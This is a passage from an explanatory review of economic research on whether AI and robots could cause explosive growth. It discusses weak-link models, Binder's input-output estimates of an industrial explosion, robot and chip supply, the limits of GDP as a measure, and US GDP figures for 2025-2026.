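where 0.5% is the yearly improvement of workers and 3% is the initial growth of total output. Above 1, growth explodes. Their full calculation gives 0.95 for the historical speed and 2.06 for the speed of the computer industry. By the rough formula, the threshold lies at an automation rate of 1.75% a year, and the rate they measured with ChatGPT is 1.7%. Nobody should rest much on a gap that small. Falling just short isn't a humble outcome either. At 0.95, growth eventually settles at 19% a year, but it takes so long to get there that it is still around 3% in 2100.

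In his essay, Jones concludes it is "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, but that weak links will delay most of the benefit. Electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy, and self-driving cars are still spreading two decades after the 2005 robot races run by DARPA, the American military research agency. He adds that the delay doesn't apply to harm, because a chain is useful only when every link holds, but breaking one is enough to do damage. An AI that was superhuman only at software could still help someone attack the financial system.

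### How fast automation would have to be

The same model also shows how fast automation would have to be for growth to be explosive. If capital's share of income is stable, income per person grows at roughly the rate at which workers improve plus the automation rate divided by (1 − σ). With σ at 0.3, growth of 30% a year would require machines to take over about 18% of the remaining human tasks every year. The set of tasks left to humans would halve about every four years, whereas at the rate Jones and Tonetti measured, it has halved about every 40.

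The elasticity σ has a fairly small effect on the required halving time, which is about 3.4 years with σ at 0.2 and about 5.4 years with σ at 0.5. An elasticity close to one would allow a much longer halving time, but then the automation of the past 70 years should have produced much faster growth than it did. Most of the disagreement about weak links is therefore about whether AI can shorten the halving time from 40 years to four.

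A forecaster who trusts the long record will expect AI, like earlier machines, not to cause explosive growth. Productivity growth in private business stayed close to 2% a year as combine harvesters, assembly lines, spreadsheets and industrial robots were introduced, and it has slowed slightly since 2000. Jones and Tonetti also cite two estimates from 2024 for the coming decade, both far too small for explosive growth. Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who questioned some of his choices of data, expected 0.7. Both estimates were made before AI gained its more recent abilities.

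Data on recent AI give a very different number. Tadepalli's figures for METR's time horizons imply that the human part of AI research halves roughly every 100 days, much faster than explosive growth requires. But this rate applies to one kind of work, most of it done on a computer. It also reflects what AI could do in a test, whereas the 40-year figure is meant to describe what firms actually handed over to machines.

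Neither trend measures how quickly machines will take over all essential work, including manual work. The historical rate comes from machines that each did a few things, so it would be a poor guide to AGI, which could do any cognitive job as soon as it existed. The METR trend provides almost no evidence about nursing or wiring. Choosing between the two trends would be easier if somebody tracked, year by year, which physical jobs robots could do at a competitive cost.

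Models in which computing power sets the pace of automation produce faster growth more easily than models that extend the historical rate. One such model, *GATE* (2025), from the research institute Epoch AI, connects advances in computing, algorithms and automation to the wider economy. Anyone can change its parameters or try out policies in an interactive version. Jones and Tonetti list work by Epoch among the studies that show how explosive growth could follow once AI automates both production and research. Their own model bases the pace of automation on what machines have done since 1950, whereas a model like *GATE* bases it on how much computing a task is assumed to need. There is no record of how much computing a task needs if no machine has yet done it.

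### Outrunning the weak links

Weak links slow growth only while they stay weak. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a study of AI in research, contrasts Jones and Tonetti's result with that of Davidson and colleagues, who find that growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The two results are compatible, because growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model, within about 40 years if progress matches the computer industry's pace.

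Automation might keep ahead of the tasks that slow growth if machines learn from data that work produces, as in the model of Farboodi and colleagues. When tasks are poor substitutes, extra capital goes to the tasks where machines have the least data, because those tasks limit output. Using machines there produces the missing data, so the machines get better at those tasks. Farboodi and colleagues show that under these conditions the spread of automation outweighs Baumol's cost disease, so capital's share of income rises rather than shrinks.

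This mechanism is attractive, and companies do seem to behave this way when they pay people to record physical tasks for robots to copy. But if more data stopped helping with a task, that task would remain a weak link however much capital went into it.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the gap between economists and AI researchers to how seriously each group takes bottlenecks. The most direct reply to Jones is Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The blogger heard Jones speak and agreed with much of the talk, but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. The post accepts the model but disputes its inputs. Jones and Tonetti's industry data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI, and the blogger thinks AI passed an important threshold about a decade ago,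 when systems began to transfer what they learned from one task to another.

Jones and Tonetti name some jobs that people seem likely to keep for at least several decades: helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. The blogger Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at any of these jobs that growth requires. Bayesian Investor attributes nearly all of the disagreement to when robots will match a typical person at general physical work. The blogger expects this around the end of the decade and reads Jones's slower scenario as implying the 2040s or later.

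The blogger is probably right that when capable robots arrive matters more than anything else in the dispute. The case for 2030 is weaker, because it rests on two research papers about robot dexterity and on the claim that the trend in METR's tests, which involve no physical work, carries over to physical tasks. The blogger also argues that robot software now needs mainly more computing and data, and that the remaining hardware problems are ordinary engineering, though self-driving cars also looked like ordinary engineering for a long time.

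A better objection is that some of the listed jobs are not needed for production to grow. A shortage of kindergarten teachers would not stop a steelworks from expanding, and robot factories could keep operating even if professional sport stayed human forever. Jones and Tonetti use one elasticity for all tasks, so in their model a task that customers merely like is as hard to do without as one that production needs. Restrepo's division of work into essential and supplementary avoids this and would shorten the list of true weak links. Output of machine-made goods could then grow explosively even if, as in Trammell's example, spending shifted towards human services and measured growth stayed low.

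Bayesian Investor also argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. That goes too far, because even if machines did everything, output would still depend on whichever machine task improved most slowly, and would depend on it heavily if the elasticity were 0.3. The difference is that an economy can build more machines but not more people or, as Conversable Economist points out, more land. Bayesian Investor expects the weak links after 2030 to be things like energy.

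## How fast robots and factories could multiply

Once machines can do every job, growth depends on how quickly the economy can make more machines. A robot needs motors, motors need copper and steel, and a steel mill needs ore, electricity and machinery. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses US government statistics to trace these supply chains in a series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), and a shorter essay, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He concludes that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, with no new technology apart from the AI and the robots.

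### Tracing what every industry needs

An input-output table shows what each industry buys from every other. For example, the entry for steel in car-making is the dollars of steel that go into each dollar of cars. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns and how quickly they wear out. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. Binder reports that in 1945 Leontief projected US steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

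A hypothetical economy with two industries shows how such tables yield a growth rate. Its steel mills and machine factories run without people. Each machine in a mill makes 10 tonnes of steel a year. Each machine in a factory makes two new machines a year, using 5 tonnes of steel for each. A tenth of all machines wear out every year. With 100 machines, the economy grows fastest if it puts 50 in each industry. The mills then make 500 tonnes of steel, exactly enough for the factories to make 100 machines. Ten of those replace worn-out machines, so the economy ends the year with 190 machines, a growth rate of 90% a year.

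The 90% is this economy's von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which it can grow if it reinvests all its output. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate it for any number of industries. In symbols, it is the largest g that satisfies

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where x lists the output of every industry. The right-hand side lists the uses of that output: materials for production (Ax), replacements for worn-out equipment (Dx) and new equipment for growth (gBx). Nothing is left for people to consume.

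An economy with the wrong mix of industries grows more slowly at first. With 90 machines in mills and 10 in factories, the example economy would make only 20 machines in its first year and grow by 10%, while most of its mills stood idle. If it sent every new machine to the factories, its growth rate would rise to 43% in the second year and soon approach 90%.

Replacing workers with robots lowers the top growth rate less if the robots are cheap. If every machine needed robots that cost a tenth as much as the machine, the rate would fall from 90% to about 81%.

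### Doubling in about a year

Binder does this calculation for 398 US industries, using their 2017 production methods. He replaces all workers with computing and adds robot bodies where the work is physical. His growth rates compound continuously, so a rate of 0.56 a year means growth of 75% over the year. On this scale, the 30% threshold for explosive growth is 0.26.

| Use of equipment | Growth rate | Growth over a year | Doubling time | Doubling time with ten times the robot and computing costs |
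|---|---|---|---|---|
| As at present | 0.56 | 75% | 15 months | 25 months |
| Full capacity in existing shifts | 0.72 | 105% | 12 months | 20 months |
| Round the clock, with stops for maintenance and cooling | 0.79 | 120% | 10.5 months | 18 months |
| Every hour of the year, with no stops | 1.26 | 253% | 6.6 months | 12 months |

In his essay, Binder says that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth. His own figures don't support this. If equipment were used as much as it is now, the economy would take 25 months to double instead of 15. It would still grow by 39% a year, but that leaves much less room for the delays and consumption that the table ignores.

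Today's economy lacks the workers for many more factories, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. In an economy growing at the maximum rate, construction would rise from about 5% of output to 20%, and machinery from 1% to 17%. Robots would make up only 1.4% and data centres 0.5%. All these figures are for physical output, which may grow at a very different rate from GDP.

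A member of the Effective Altruism Forum who introduced Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), comments that these analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. This is fair, because Binder starts from full automation. His results are relevant only if robots can replace people throughout industry at roughly the cost he assumes.

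### What a robot costs and what it can do

Binder's example is a humanoid robot that costs $30,000 and replaces a person who costs $30 an hour. A robot that worked all 8,760 hours in a year would do about $263,000 of work and pay for itself in six weeks. This assumes that the robot never stops for charging or repairs, works as fast and as well as a person, and always has something useful to do. The calculation also leaves out the cost of the computing that controls the robot, which Binder prices separately.

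The payback time is very sensitive to these assumptions:

| Price | Hours worked a year | Speed compared with a person | Time to pay for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 8,760 | The same | 6 weeks |
| $30,000 | 4,000 | Half | 6 months |
| $100,000 | 4,000 | Half | 20 months |
| $100,000 | 2,000 | A quarter | 6 years 8 months |

In the last row, the robot might well wear out before it had paid for itself.

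His growth rates depend less on robot performance than the six-week figure might suggest. He assumes that a $30,000 robot does the work of about four full-time employees, or $7,500 per worker replaced. The column for tenfold costs therefore applies to a $75,000 robot that replaces only one worker.

Prices in that range look achievable. Binder notes that the Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid, the G1, for about $13,500, and that Tesla reportedly aims to sell its full-size Optimus for $20,000. Both use parts similar to those in cars. But full-size humanoids now cost much more. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts them in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, while *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) gives a production cost of $30,000 to $150,000.

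The humanoid robot industry's output is tiny. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) uses an estimate of roughly 10,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, but notes that nobody keeps a reliable count.

Performance is the weakest part of the case. Binder's examples of what robots can do with current AI are folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes. He argues that better AI will solve the problem because the hardware is already good enough. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate through robots. These examples show that a machine under skilled control can do delicate work. But remote control has been worthwhile only where a person could not be present, so they provide little evidence that a cheap robot could do ordinary work for years without breaking down. Binder doesn't say how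 long today's humanoids run between failures, a figure the payback calculation needs.

### Starting from today's economy

Like the example economy with too many steel mills, the US economy has the wrong mix of industries to grow at the maximum rate, because it has far too few machine-tool factories. Binder models the shift to the fastest-growing mix with a simpler table of 71 industries. In the model, a planner chooses investments to reach that mix as soon as possible while people keep consuming as much as they do now.

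Machinery and metals double within months in this model. Electricity takes longer because it is already a large industry and power stations need a lot of equipment. Every other industry needs energy, so Binder treats electricity and other utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size.

| Output of utilities, compared with today | Present use of equipment | Round-the-clock use |
|---|---|---|
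| 2 times | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

The first doubling takes longest because the economy must also build up its heavy industry. It takes 4.3 years, and the second another 2.3, assuming round-the-clock use, half of output invested and an average construction delay of half a year. If only 30% of output is invested and the delay is a year, the first doubling takes 6.7 years.

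These times are probably too short for a real economy. The planner knows from the first day that full automation has arrived and never builds the wrong factory. Real investors would have to learn which robots worked and compete for machine tools from the few companies that make them. But Binder points out that the economy may already have shifted towards automation and heavy industry by the time AI can do every job, which would save some time.

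Slow adoption by most firms would matter surprisingly little. In a simpler version of the model, outside investors put a share of GDP into a separate group of fully automated factories, which then reinvest everything they make. If investors contribute 13% of GDP a year, about what the US spends on structures, equipment and housing, total output doubles in about five years. If they contribute only 0.1%, it doubles in about twelve years, because the automated factories need only about seven extra doublings to make up for a start 130 times smaller.

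### Construction, consumption and running out of oil

A factory that takes two years to build ties up steel and machinery that could have been used to make more machinery. At today's growth rates, the lost growth is small. In an economy that doubles every ten months, the same materials could have multiplied more than fivefold in those two years. But builders install the last parts just before the factory opens, so the average part sits unused for only about half the construction time.

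Binder cites Tesla's Shanghai factory, which took 168 days to build, but says most factories take one to two years. If buildings have an average delay of two years and equipment has none, his growth rate for round-the-clock use falls from 0.79 to 0.49.

Minerals make less difference because mining is only about 1% of output. As the best deposits run out, miners have to dig and crush more rock for each tonne of metal. Binder expects copper, nickel, lead and zinc to need two to three times as much mining equipment per tonne over the first several doublings of the economy, and iron about 1.5 times as much. Together, these increases reduce the growth rate by about 0.02.

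Oil is harder to replace. People have already extracted about half of all the oil they can recover, and building the equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the rest. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much of it would be catastrophic for the climate. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would grow at 0.50 with nuclear power, or 0.45 with solar power and four hours of battery storage. The solar figure is too high because four hours of storage is not enough to get through the night, an objection that a reader of the series raised and Binder accepted.

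The effect of consumption depends on how much people choose to save. Binder uses a standard formula for the best growth rate from the point of view of someone who cares about both present and future consumption:

growth rate = (r − ρ)/θ

where r is the von Neumann growth rate, ρ measures impatience and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. The table adds each of these effects in turn. In the last row, ρ is 0.1 and θ is 1.5, the values that reproduce Binder's results.

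| Effects included | Growth over a year, present use | Growth over a year, round-the-clock use | Growth over a year, no stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 84% | 134% | 297% |
| Cost of robots and computing | 75% | 120% | 253% |
| Twice the equipment for mining and fuels | 67% | 101% | 232% |
| Construction and delivery delays | 57% | 80% | 159% |
| Consumption | 26% | 38% | 77% |

Consumption reduces growth more than all the physical limits in the table, and if equipment is used only as much as it is now, consumption leaves growth below the explosive threshold. Binder reports that estimates of θ range from about 1 to 2. If θ were 2, growth in the middle column would also be slightly below the threshold, at 28%.

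In the middle column, growth passes 30% only if people reinvest at least 44% of what remains after replacing worn-out equipment. Binder thinks they would reinvest that much or more, because a company or country that consumed half its output would soon fall behind a rival that reinvested everything. If two countries started at the same size, the one that reinvested everything would be twice as large as the other after two years. That may be right for companies and armies in a race, but input-output tables cannot support it because it is a claim about politics and human behaviour.

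Switching to solar power would also lower the figure in the last row. If construction delays slowed a solar economy in the same proportion and its people consumed according to the same formula, it would grow by a little over 20% a year, even with equipment running around the clock. That is far more than most economists expect from AI, but it isn't explosive. With 2017 methods, explosive growth depends on high saving, fossil fuels, or very intensive use of equipment.

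### Methods that suit robots

Binder expects an automated economy to move away from 2017 methods. Factories built for robots would need no offices, canteens or driver's cabs. They could also use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. A machine that lasts 30 years makes sense when growth is slow, but an economy that doubles every year would be a billion times as large by the time the machine wore out. For nearly all of its working life, the machine would contribute a negligible share of total output.

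Older production methods would also speed up growth. American industry has spent 70 years replacing workers with expensive equipment, and Binder calculates that this has more than halved the fastest possible growth rate with free labour since 1947. If robots made labour cheap again, some of the old methods would become the best ones. Combining such changes, he estimates a maximum growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months, before allowing for consumption.

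Some of these gains are much better established than others. An automated mine clearly needs no payroll department. But the estimates of how cheaply firms could build short-lived equipment came from the AI model Claude and aren't based on measurements. Binder also assumes AI would eliminate the time companies spend waiting for permits, but governments might not allow this.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* also considers methods beyond existing ones, starting with energy. An energy system that takes a year to produce the energy needed to build it can't grow faster than a rate of 1 per year. Binder estimates that this payback time is about 1.6 years for today's solar power, including the energy its suppliers use. He then designs a solar power system with thin panels and iron-based batteries that needs to last only one year. Even counting the factories that build it, such a system could double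 in about 16 days.

The design needs a type of solar cell that no company yet makes at scale. It also covers only energy, and Binder thinks robots and chips may be harder to speed up because their supply chains are longer. The 16-day figure is therefore best read as evidence that energy need not limit growth in the long run.

### Three stages of industrial growth

Davidson and Hadshar expect rapid industrial growth to begin before robots can replace manual workers. AI would plan and manage the work, watch workers through cameras, and tell each of them what to do next. Davidson and Hadshar call this AI-directed human labour and estimate that it could raise physical output about tenfold. In an online summary of *The Industrial Explosion*, they say this could happen within a few years. If it took five years, output would grow by 58% a year without any new robots.

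Their tenfold estimate combines a twofold gain from better workers, a threefold gain from better-run firms and a twofold gain from office workers moving to manual jobs. The first two figures come from studies of how much the best workers and firms outperform the average. But the best firms tend to employ better workers, so multiplying the two gains counts part of the benefit twice.

Binder is much more cautious about how far management can close such gaps. He assumes AI would close about a third of the gap between the average factory and the best, since the rest comes from pricing, location and errors in the data. That would raise a typical factory's output by 10% to 15%. Using his figure for firms would reduce the total gain from tenfold to between fourfold and fivefold.

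In the second stage, robot factories build more robots and more factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways that these could initially double in about a year. The first method starts from US manufacturing in 2022, when output was worth about half as much as the sector's buildings and equipment. That implies a doubling time of about two years, which they shorten because AI would manage factories better. The second method starts with a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year and so pays for itself in five months. They lengthen this to about a year, mainly because builders can't put up new factories that quickly.

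This agrees well with Binder's result, but the two estimates aren't independent. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first method, and both estimates use US data on the value of equipment. Binder's calculation is more thorough because it also counts the mines and power stations that factories rely on.

Growth would then speed up as robots got cheaper. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles, based on past price falls in other industries. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and infinitely many would fit into six years. Physical limits would end the acceleration before then. The estimate for robots themselves comes from an investment firm that doesn't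 publish its data.

The last stage, nanotechnology, is the roughest part of what Davidson and Hadshar describe as a rough research note. In this stage, tiny machines build other things on a very small scale. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the number of machines might eventually double in days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. No industrial data support this. Flies and rats show that something with a brain can reproduce quickly, but they grow from food that other organisms have made, and they can't build infrastructure such as power lines.

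### How many humanoids companies could make

In Binder's transition model with round-the-clock use, the US has about 20 million robots after four years and hundreds of millions after eight. Going from 10,000 to 20 million in four years would mean doubling about every four and a half months. That is faster than the economy as a whole could grow with 2017 methods, but a new industry can grow this fast for a while by taking over factories, parts and workers from older ones such as car-making.

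Binder checks his figures against a 2025 estimate by Epoch AI, which is based on the supply of humanoid parts. Epoch thought companies could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand suddenly jumped. It also found that established kinds of robot have doubled every 10 to 16 months.

Zaccone and colleagues use a slower scenario, based partly on a Morgan Stanley forecast, in which the number of humanoids reaches a billion in 2050. The scenario implies only about 640,000 in use in 2030, and a doubling every 18 months on average between 2025 and 2050. It is slower mostly because it assumes that buyers adopt humanoids gradually, whereas Epoch asked how many industry could make if buyers wanted as many as possible.

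Neither estimate requires robots to build robots. Zaccone and colleagues add that possibility separately, with a condition for when it would sustain itself:

(r/δ) · e^(Ka) > 1

Here r is the number of new robots that each existing robot helps to make in a year, δ is the share of robots that wear out each year, a is the number of robots relative to one billion, and K measures how much more productive robots become as their numbers grow. If robots last five years on average, δ is 0.2. If K is also zero, each robot must account for more than one new robot every five years for their number to grow.

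This is harder than it sounds because r counts only what robots themselves contribute, and today people do most of the work in robot factories and in the mines and mills that supply them. Zaccone and colleagues say that no production data exist for estimating how robots affect their own production. Such data would provide one of the clearest early signs of whether Binder's scenario had begun.

### Whether chips would hold it back

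One of the most common objections is that chip factories are too complicated to double every year. Binder replies that his economy would need relatively few chips. By his central estimate, a server with eight AI chips could do the thinking of about 130 workers, so replacing all 165 million American workers would take roughly 10 million chips. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the current doubling time of AI chip production at about a year.

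The reply depends on how much computing it takes to match a person. Binder bases his estimate on the human brain, and the plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. If each worker took a hundred times as much computing as he assumes, the US would need a billion chips, but his calculations only go up to ten times as much computing per worker. He expects AI to become more efficient. If the cost of a fixed AI workload kept falling fourfold a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues estimate, a hundredfold gap would close in a little over three years.

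Input-output tables are also poorly suited to finding this kind of bottleneck, because a single industry in the table can include both ordinary products that many factories make and a critical one that only a few can make. Binder has told a reader that he is sceptical of a chip shortage, but that he has not investigated it in detail and one might not show up in the data. He suggests that industry could make more of the older types of chip even if the most advanced ones remained scarce. That would work only if AI ran well enough on the older types.

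### Jobs that people still have to do

Some industrial tasks might resist automation even after robots become common. Binder replies that people who lost other jobs could do the remaining work. If people still had to do one task in 20, the economy could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. At the growth rates in his first table, from 0.56 to 1.26 a year, 20-fold growth would take about 2.4 to 5.4 years. He expects that the last tasks will probably be automated by then.

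This assumes workers can move between tasks, and the limit is much lower if they can't. A laid-off accountant might learn to inspect welds, but perhaps not to repair a chip-making machine. Doctors, lawyers and babysitters matter less here because factories can multiply without them.

### Who would buy the output

Readers of the series have also asked who would want so many goods, since people don't need a new car every other day. In an economy growing at full speed, most output would be machinery, metals and buildings, bought by other factories. But demand from factories only postpones the problem, because investors pay for factories in the expectation that somebody will want the eventual products.

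Like Erdil and Besiroglu, Binder points to how much most people still lack. Giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, and cheap production would create demand for things like custom-built mansions and round-the-clock personal care. If output doubled every year, the economy would reach that level less than three and a half years after the transition. Demand could therefore support a short period of explosive growth fairly easily. For growth to continue at that speed for decades, people would have to want things nobody has thought of yet, or governments and companies would have to keep building to outdo their rivals.

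## What GDP records of AI's contribution

Binder's growth rates are for physical output, which can grow faster than GDP. GDP weights each product by its price, and the products that multiply fastest tend to become cheap. An economy that doubled its output of steel, robots and mansions every year might therefore not double its GDP every year, and AI could transform an economy while GDP grew at a fairly ordinary rate.

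### From quantities to a growth rate

Nobody can add a tonne of wheat to a haircut, so statisticians start from what people spend on each. To find real growth, they estimate how much the quantity of every product has changed, then average the changes, weighting each by its share of spending:

growth of real GDP = sum of (share of spending × growth in quantity)

If bread takes 20% of spending and bakers make 5% more of it, bread adds one percentage point to growth. Statisticians keep updating the shares as prices change, a method called chain-weighting.

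The formula limits how much a small industry can add to GDP growth. Suppose one industry accounts for 4% of spending and everything else grows by 2%. For GDP to grow by 30%, that industry would have to produce about eight times as much as the year before. To sustain that rate, it would have to do the same the next year without losing any of its share of spending, but a product that is suddenly eight times as plentiful usually gets much cheaper.

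### A hundred times as much computing

Suppose an economy produces only computing and nursing, and people spend 10% of their money on computing. If the output of computing then rises a hundredfold while the amount of nursing stays the same, the effect on GDP depends on how easily computing can replace nursing.

| Elasticity of substitution | GDP, compared with the start | Share of spending on computing afterwards |
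|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.11 times | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1.58 times | 10% |
| 2 | 3.6 times | 53% |

In the first row, people have so little use for the extra computing that its price, relative to nursing, falls to a ten-thousandth of what it was. Most of the gain in GDP comes from the first increases in computing. The first doubling adds 5%, while going from ten times the original amount to a hundred times adds only 1%.

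Measured at the original prices, GDP would have grown almost 11-fold, compared with only 0.1% at the final prices. Using the original prices overstates growth because it counts the hundredth unit of computing as being worth as much as the first. Trammell (2026) makes the same point in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* by imagining that the oceans turn into orange juice. GDP measured at the old price of juice would be astronomical, even though people would have gained only plentiful free juice.

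If the computing in this example is AI, the three measures of dependence on AI differ widely in the first row. AI's income share is 0.1%. Its task share is a half if computing and nursing count as one task each, or a tenth if spending before the change reflected the hours each task took. Without AI, output would be zero. Losing half of the computing would reduce GDP by only 0.1%, but losing 99.9% of it would reduce GDP by more than half.

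### Computers since 1940

The computer industry has behaved somewhat like the first row. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, estimates that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. Yet in a chart by Jones that starts in 1985, information technology's share of US value added stays between about 3% and 4.5%. Value added is an industry's sales minus what it buys from other industries.

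Banks, airlines and hospitals could hardly operate today without computers. AI could also become indispensable while AI companies and chip makers earn a few per cent of GDP, but only as long as some essential work stays scarce, as nursing does in the example.

Products that get cheaper don't always lose their share of spending. Nordhaus compared price changes with spending changes in 89 categories of American consumption since 1929. On average, the categories with the fastest price falls lost a little of their share, which reduced consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. But six categories related to information technology, as a group, gained share while their prices fell.

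### More goods and less growth

In these examples, GDP understates the growth of physical output, but it still rises when people become better off. Trammell argues that GDP can fail to rise even when people become better off. GDP is a reliable guide to living standards if everyone has the same tastes and richer people buy the same mix of things as poorer people, only more of each. Economists call such tastes homothetic. Real tastes are not homothetic, since a billionaire spends a much smaller share of his money on basic food than a starving person does.

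In one of Trammell's examples, an economy produces only food, and its output grows by 5% a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1% a year. People have as much food as they would have had anyway, plus music, so they are better off. But as food becomes abundant, they spend a growing share of their money on music, and GDP growth falls from 5% towards 1%.

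Suppose the quartets later disappear. GDP falls further, and the economy now produces exactly the same food as one that never had music, but its GDP is lower. Real GDP therefore depends on the path an economy has taken as well as its current output.

Trammell extends this to a long list of goods. Output of the first grows by 5% a year, the second by 2.5%, the third by 1.7%, and the nth by 5/n per cent. Since spending eventually moves to the slowest-growing good, an economy that invents ten goods ends up growing at 0.5% a year, and its people are better off than those in a one-good economy growing at 5%. Even in such a world, richer countries would have higher GDP than poorer ones, and GDP would rise over the centuries as life improved. So the correlation between GDP and prosperity doesn't show that a future with faster GDP growth would be better.

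The list is contrived, and Trammell acknowledges that output of many recent inventions, such as semiconductors, has grown faster than output of older goods. He argues that a wider variety of goods might still slow growth, because researchers who work on more products make less progress on each, and because companies that learn from production learn slowly while they make only a few units. Both reasons are plausible, but he doesn't estimate how often they would matter. His claim that GDP and prosperity are only weakly related across possible futures is also a judgement he hasn't tested with measurements.

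In Trammell's most extreme example, every good eventually becomes free and GDP growth never changes. Books are a partial case, since anyone can open as many free copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, but people spend their money on new books, which are still scarce. In the model, people buy only goods that are less than one period away from becoming free. A good that is i periods away has a weight in spending of −4i·ln i, and consumption of it grows at a rate of −1/(i·ln i). The product is 4 for every i, so the economy grows at a rate of 4 per period forever. If a period lasts 200 years, that is 2% a year, the long-run growth rate of US income per person. Trammell tentatively suggests that something like this helps to explain why growth in rich countries has been so steady.

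Robots that could make everything would not necessarily raise measured GDP growth. If they made only existing goods and tastes were homothetic, GDP would grow as fast as the robots could multiply. Trammell thinks that could be very fast, because an octopus can have 250,000 offspring in a year. This comparison has the same weakness as Davidson and Hadshar's with rats and fruit flies. But robots could also make many new goods, and if output of these grew more slowly than output of the old ones, measured growth could be lower than it is today even while physical output grew explosively.

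Trammell thinks there is about a 50% chance that GDP growth never exceeds ten times its present rate, which is roughly the threshold for explosive growth. If machines automate everything, the middle half of his estimates for peak growth runs from ten times to a trillion times today's rate. The range is this wide mostly because no one can infer much about GDP in conditions so far outside experience.

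### Measuring welfare without GDP

Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, try to measure living standards from what people will pay to stay alive. If workers accept $13,700 less pay to avoid a 1-in-1,000 risk of death, economists say that the value of a statistical life is $13.7 million, the figure the US Department of Transportation uses. The better life gets, the more people should be willing to pay to keep it. Money also matters less to people as they get richer, so Trammell and Jones adjust for that using interest rates:

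growth in lifetime welfare = growth in the value of a statistical life + impatience − interest rate

This measure should capture new goods, free services and cleaner air without anyone putting a price on them. It suggests that American welfare has risen five- to sevenfold since 1940, compared with about twofold if one assumes diminishing benefits from extra consumption and ignores new goods.

The method isn't ready to replace GDP. In one of the main calculations, welfare rises almost ninefold by 1980 and then falls by 0.5% a year until 2024. Most people who remember the medicine, televisions and cars of 1980 would find that fall surprising. If the correct interest rate were one percentage point lower than the one used, welfare would instead have risen by 0.5% a year over that period.

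### US growth since 2025

US GDP grew strongly in some quarters of 2025 and 2026, but nowhere near explosively. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts third-quarter growth at an annual rate of 4.3%, up from 2.2% in the second quarter. The annual rate assumes the same pace for a full year, and the increase over the three months was about 1.1%. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, shows growth of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth. Even at a steady 4.3% a year, the economy would take more than 16 years to double.

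BEA first estimated growth of 3.4% for the third quarter of 2026. According to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026), software led the upward revision to investment, mainly because statisticians had received new data on software prices. If companies spend 5% more on software and its price rises by 3%, they have bought about 2% more of it, but if new data show that the price fell by 5%, they have bought more than 10% more. Such corrections will matter more if AI makes software cheaper or better in ways that are hard to price.

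BEA's other measure, which adds up incomes instead of output, grew by 4.4%. This is little evidence that the software prices are accurate, because BEA uses the same GDP price index to adjust total income for inflation.

Building for AI clearly contributed to GDP growth. In the first estimate, business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7%. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) gives rates of 37.4% for information-processing equipment, 9.6% for software and 7.5% for research and development. The accounts have no single line for AI, so its contribution must be estimated. If information-processing equipment made up 2% of GDP, its 37.4% growth would add about 0.75 percentage points to GDP growth before allowing for imports.

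Imports could offset much of AI investment's contribution to GDP. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on imported chips. Investment rises by $10 billion, but BEA subtracts the $6 billion of imports, so GDP rises by only $4 billion. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that imports of chips and other AI-related goods surged in the third quarter.

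Data centres may also have displaced other investment. Home building fell at an annual rate of 3.3%, which Rainey attributes to competition from data centres. Boston 25 News blames high mortgage rates and notes that housing investment has fallen in six of the last seven quarters. Both explanations could be true, since builders of homes and data centres compete for some of the same workers and loans.

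Consumer spending, which makes up about two-thirds of GDP, contributed more to growth. It grew at a rate of 3.8% in the first estimate, enough to add about 2.5 percentage points before subtracting imports. Rainey quotes an economist at BNP Paribas who says the AI build-out is supporting growth but is "not the only thing driving economic growth".

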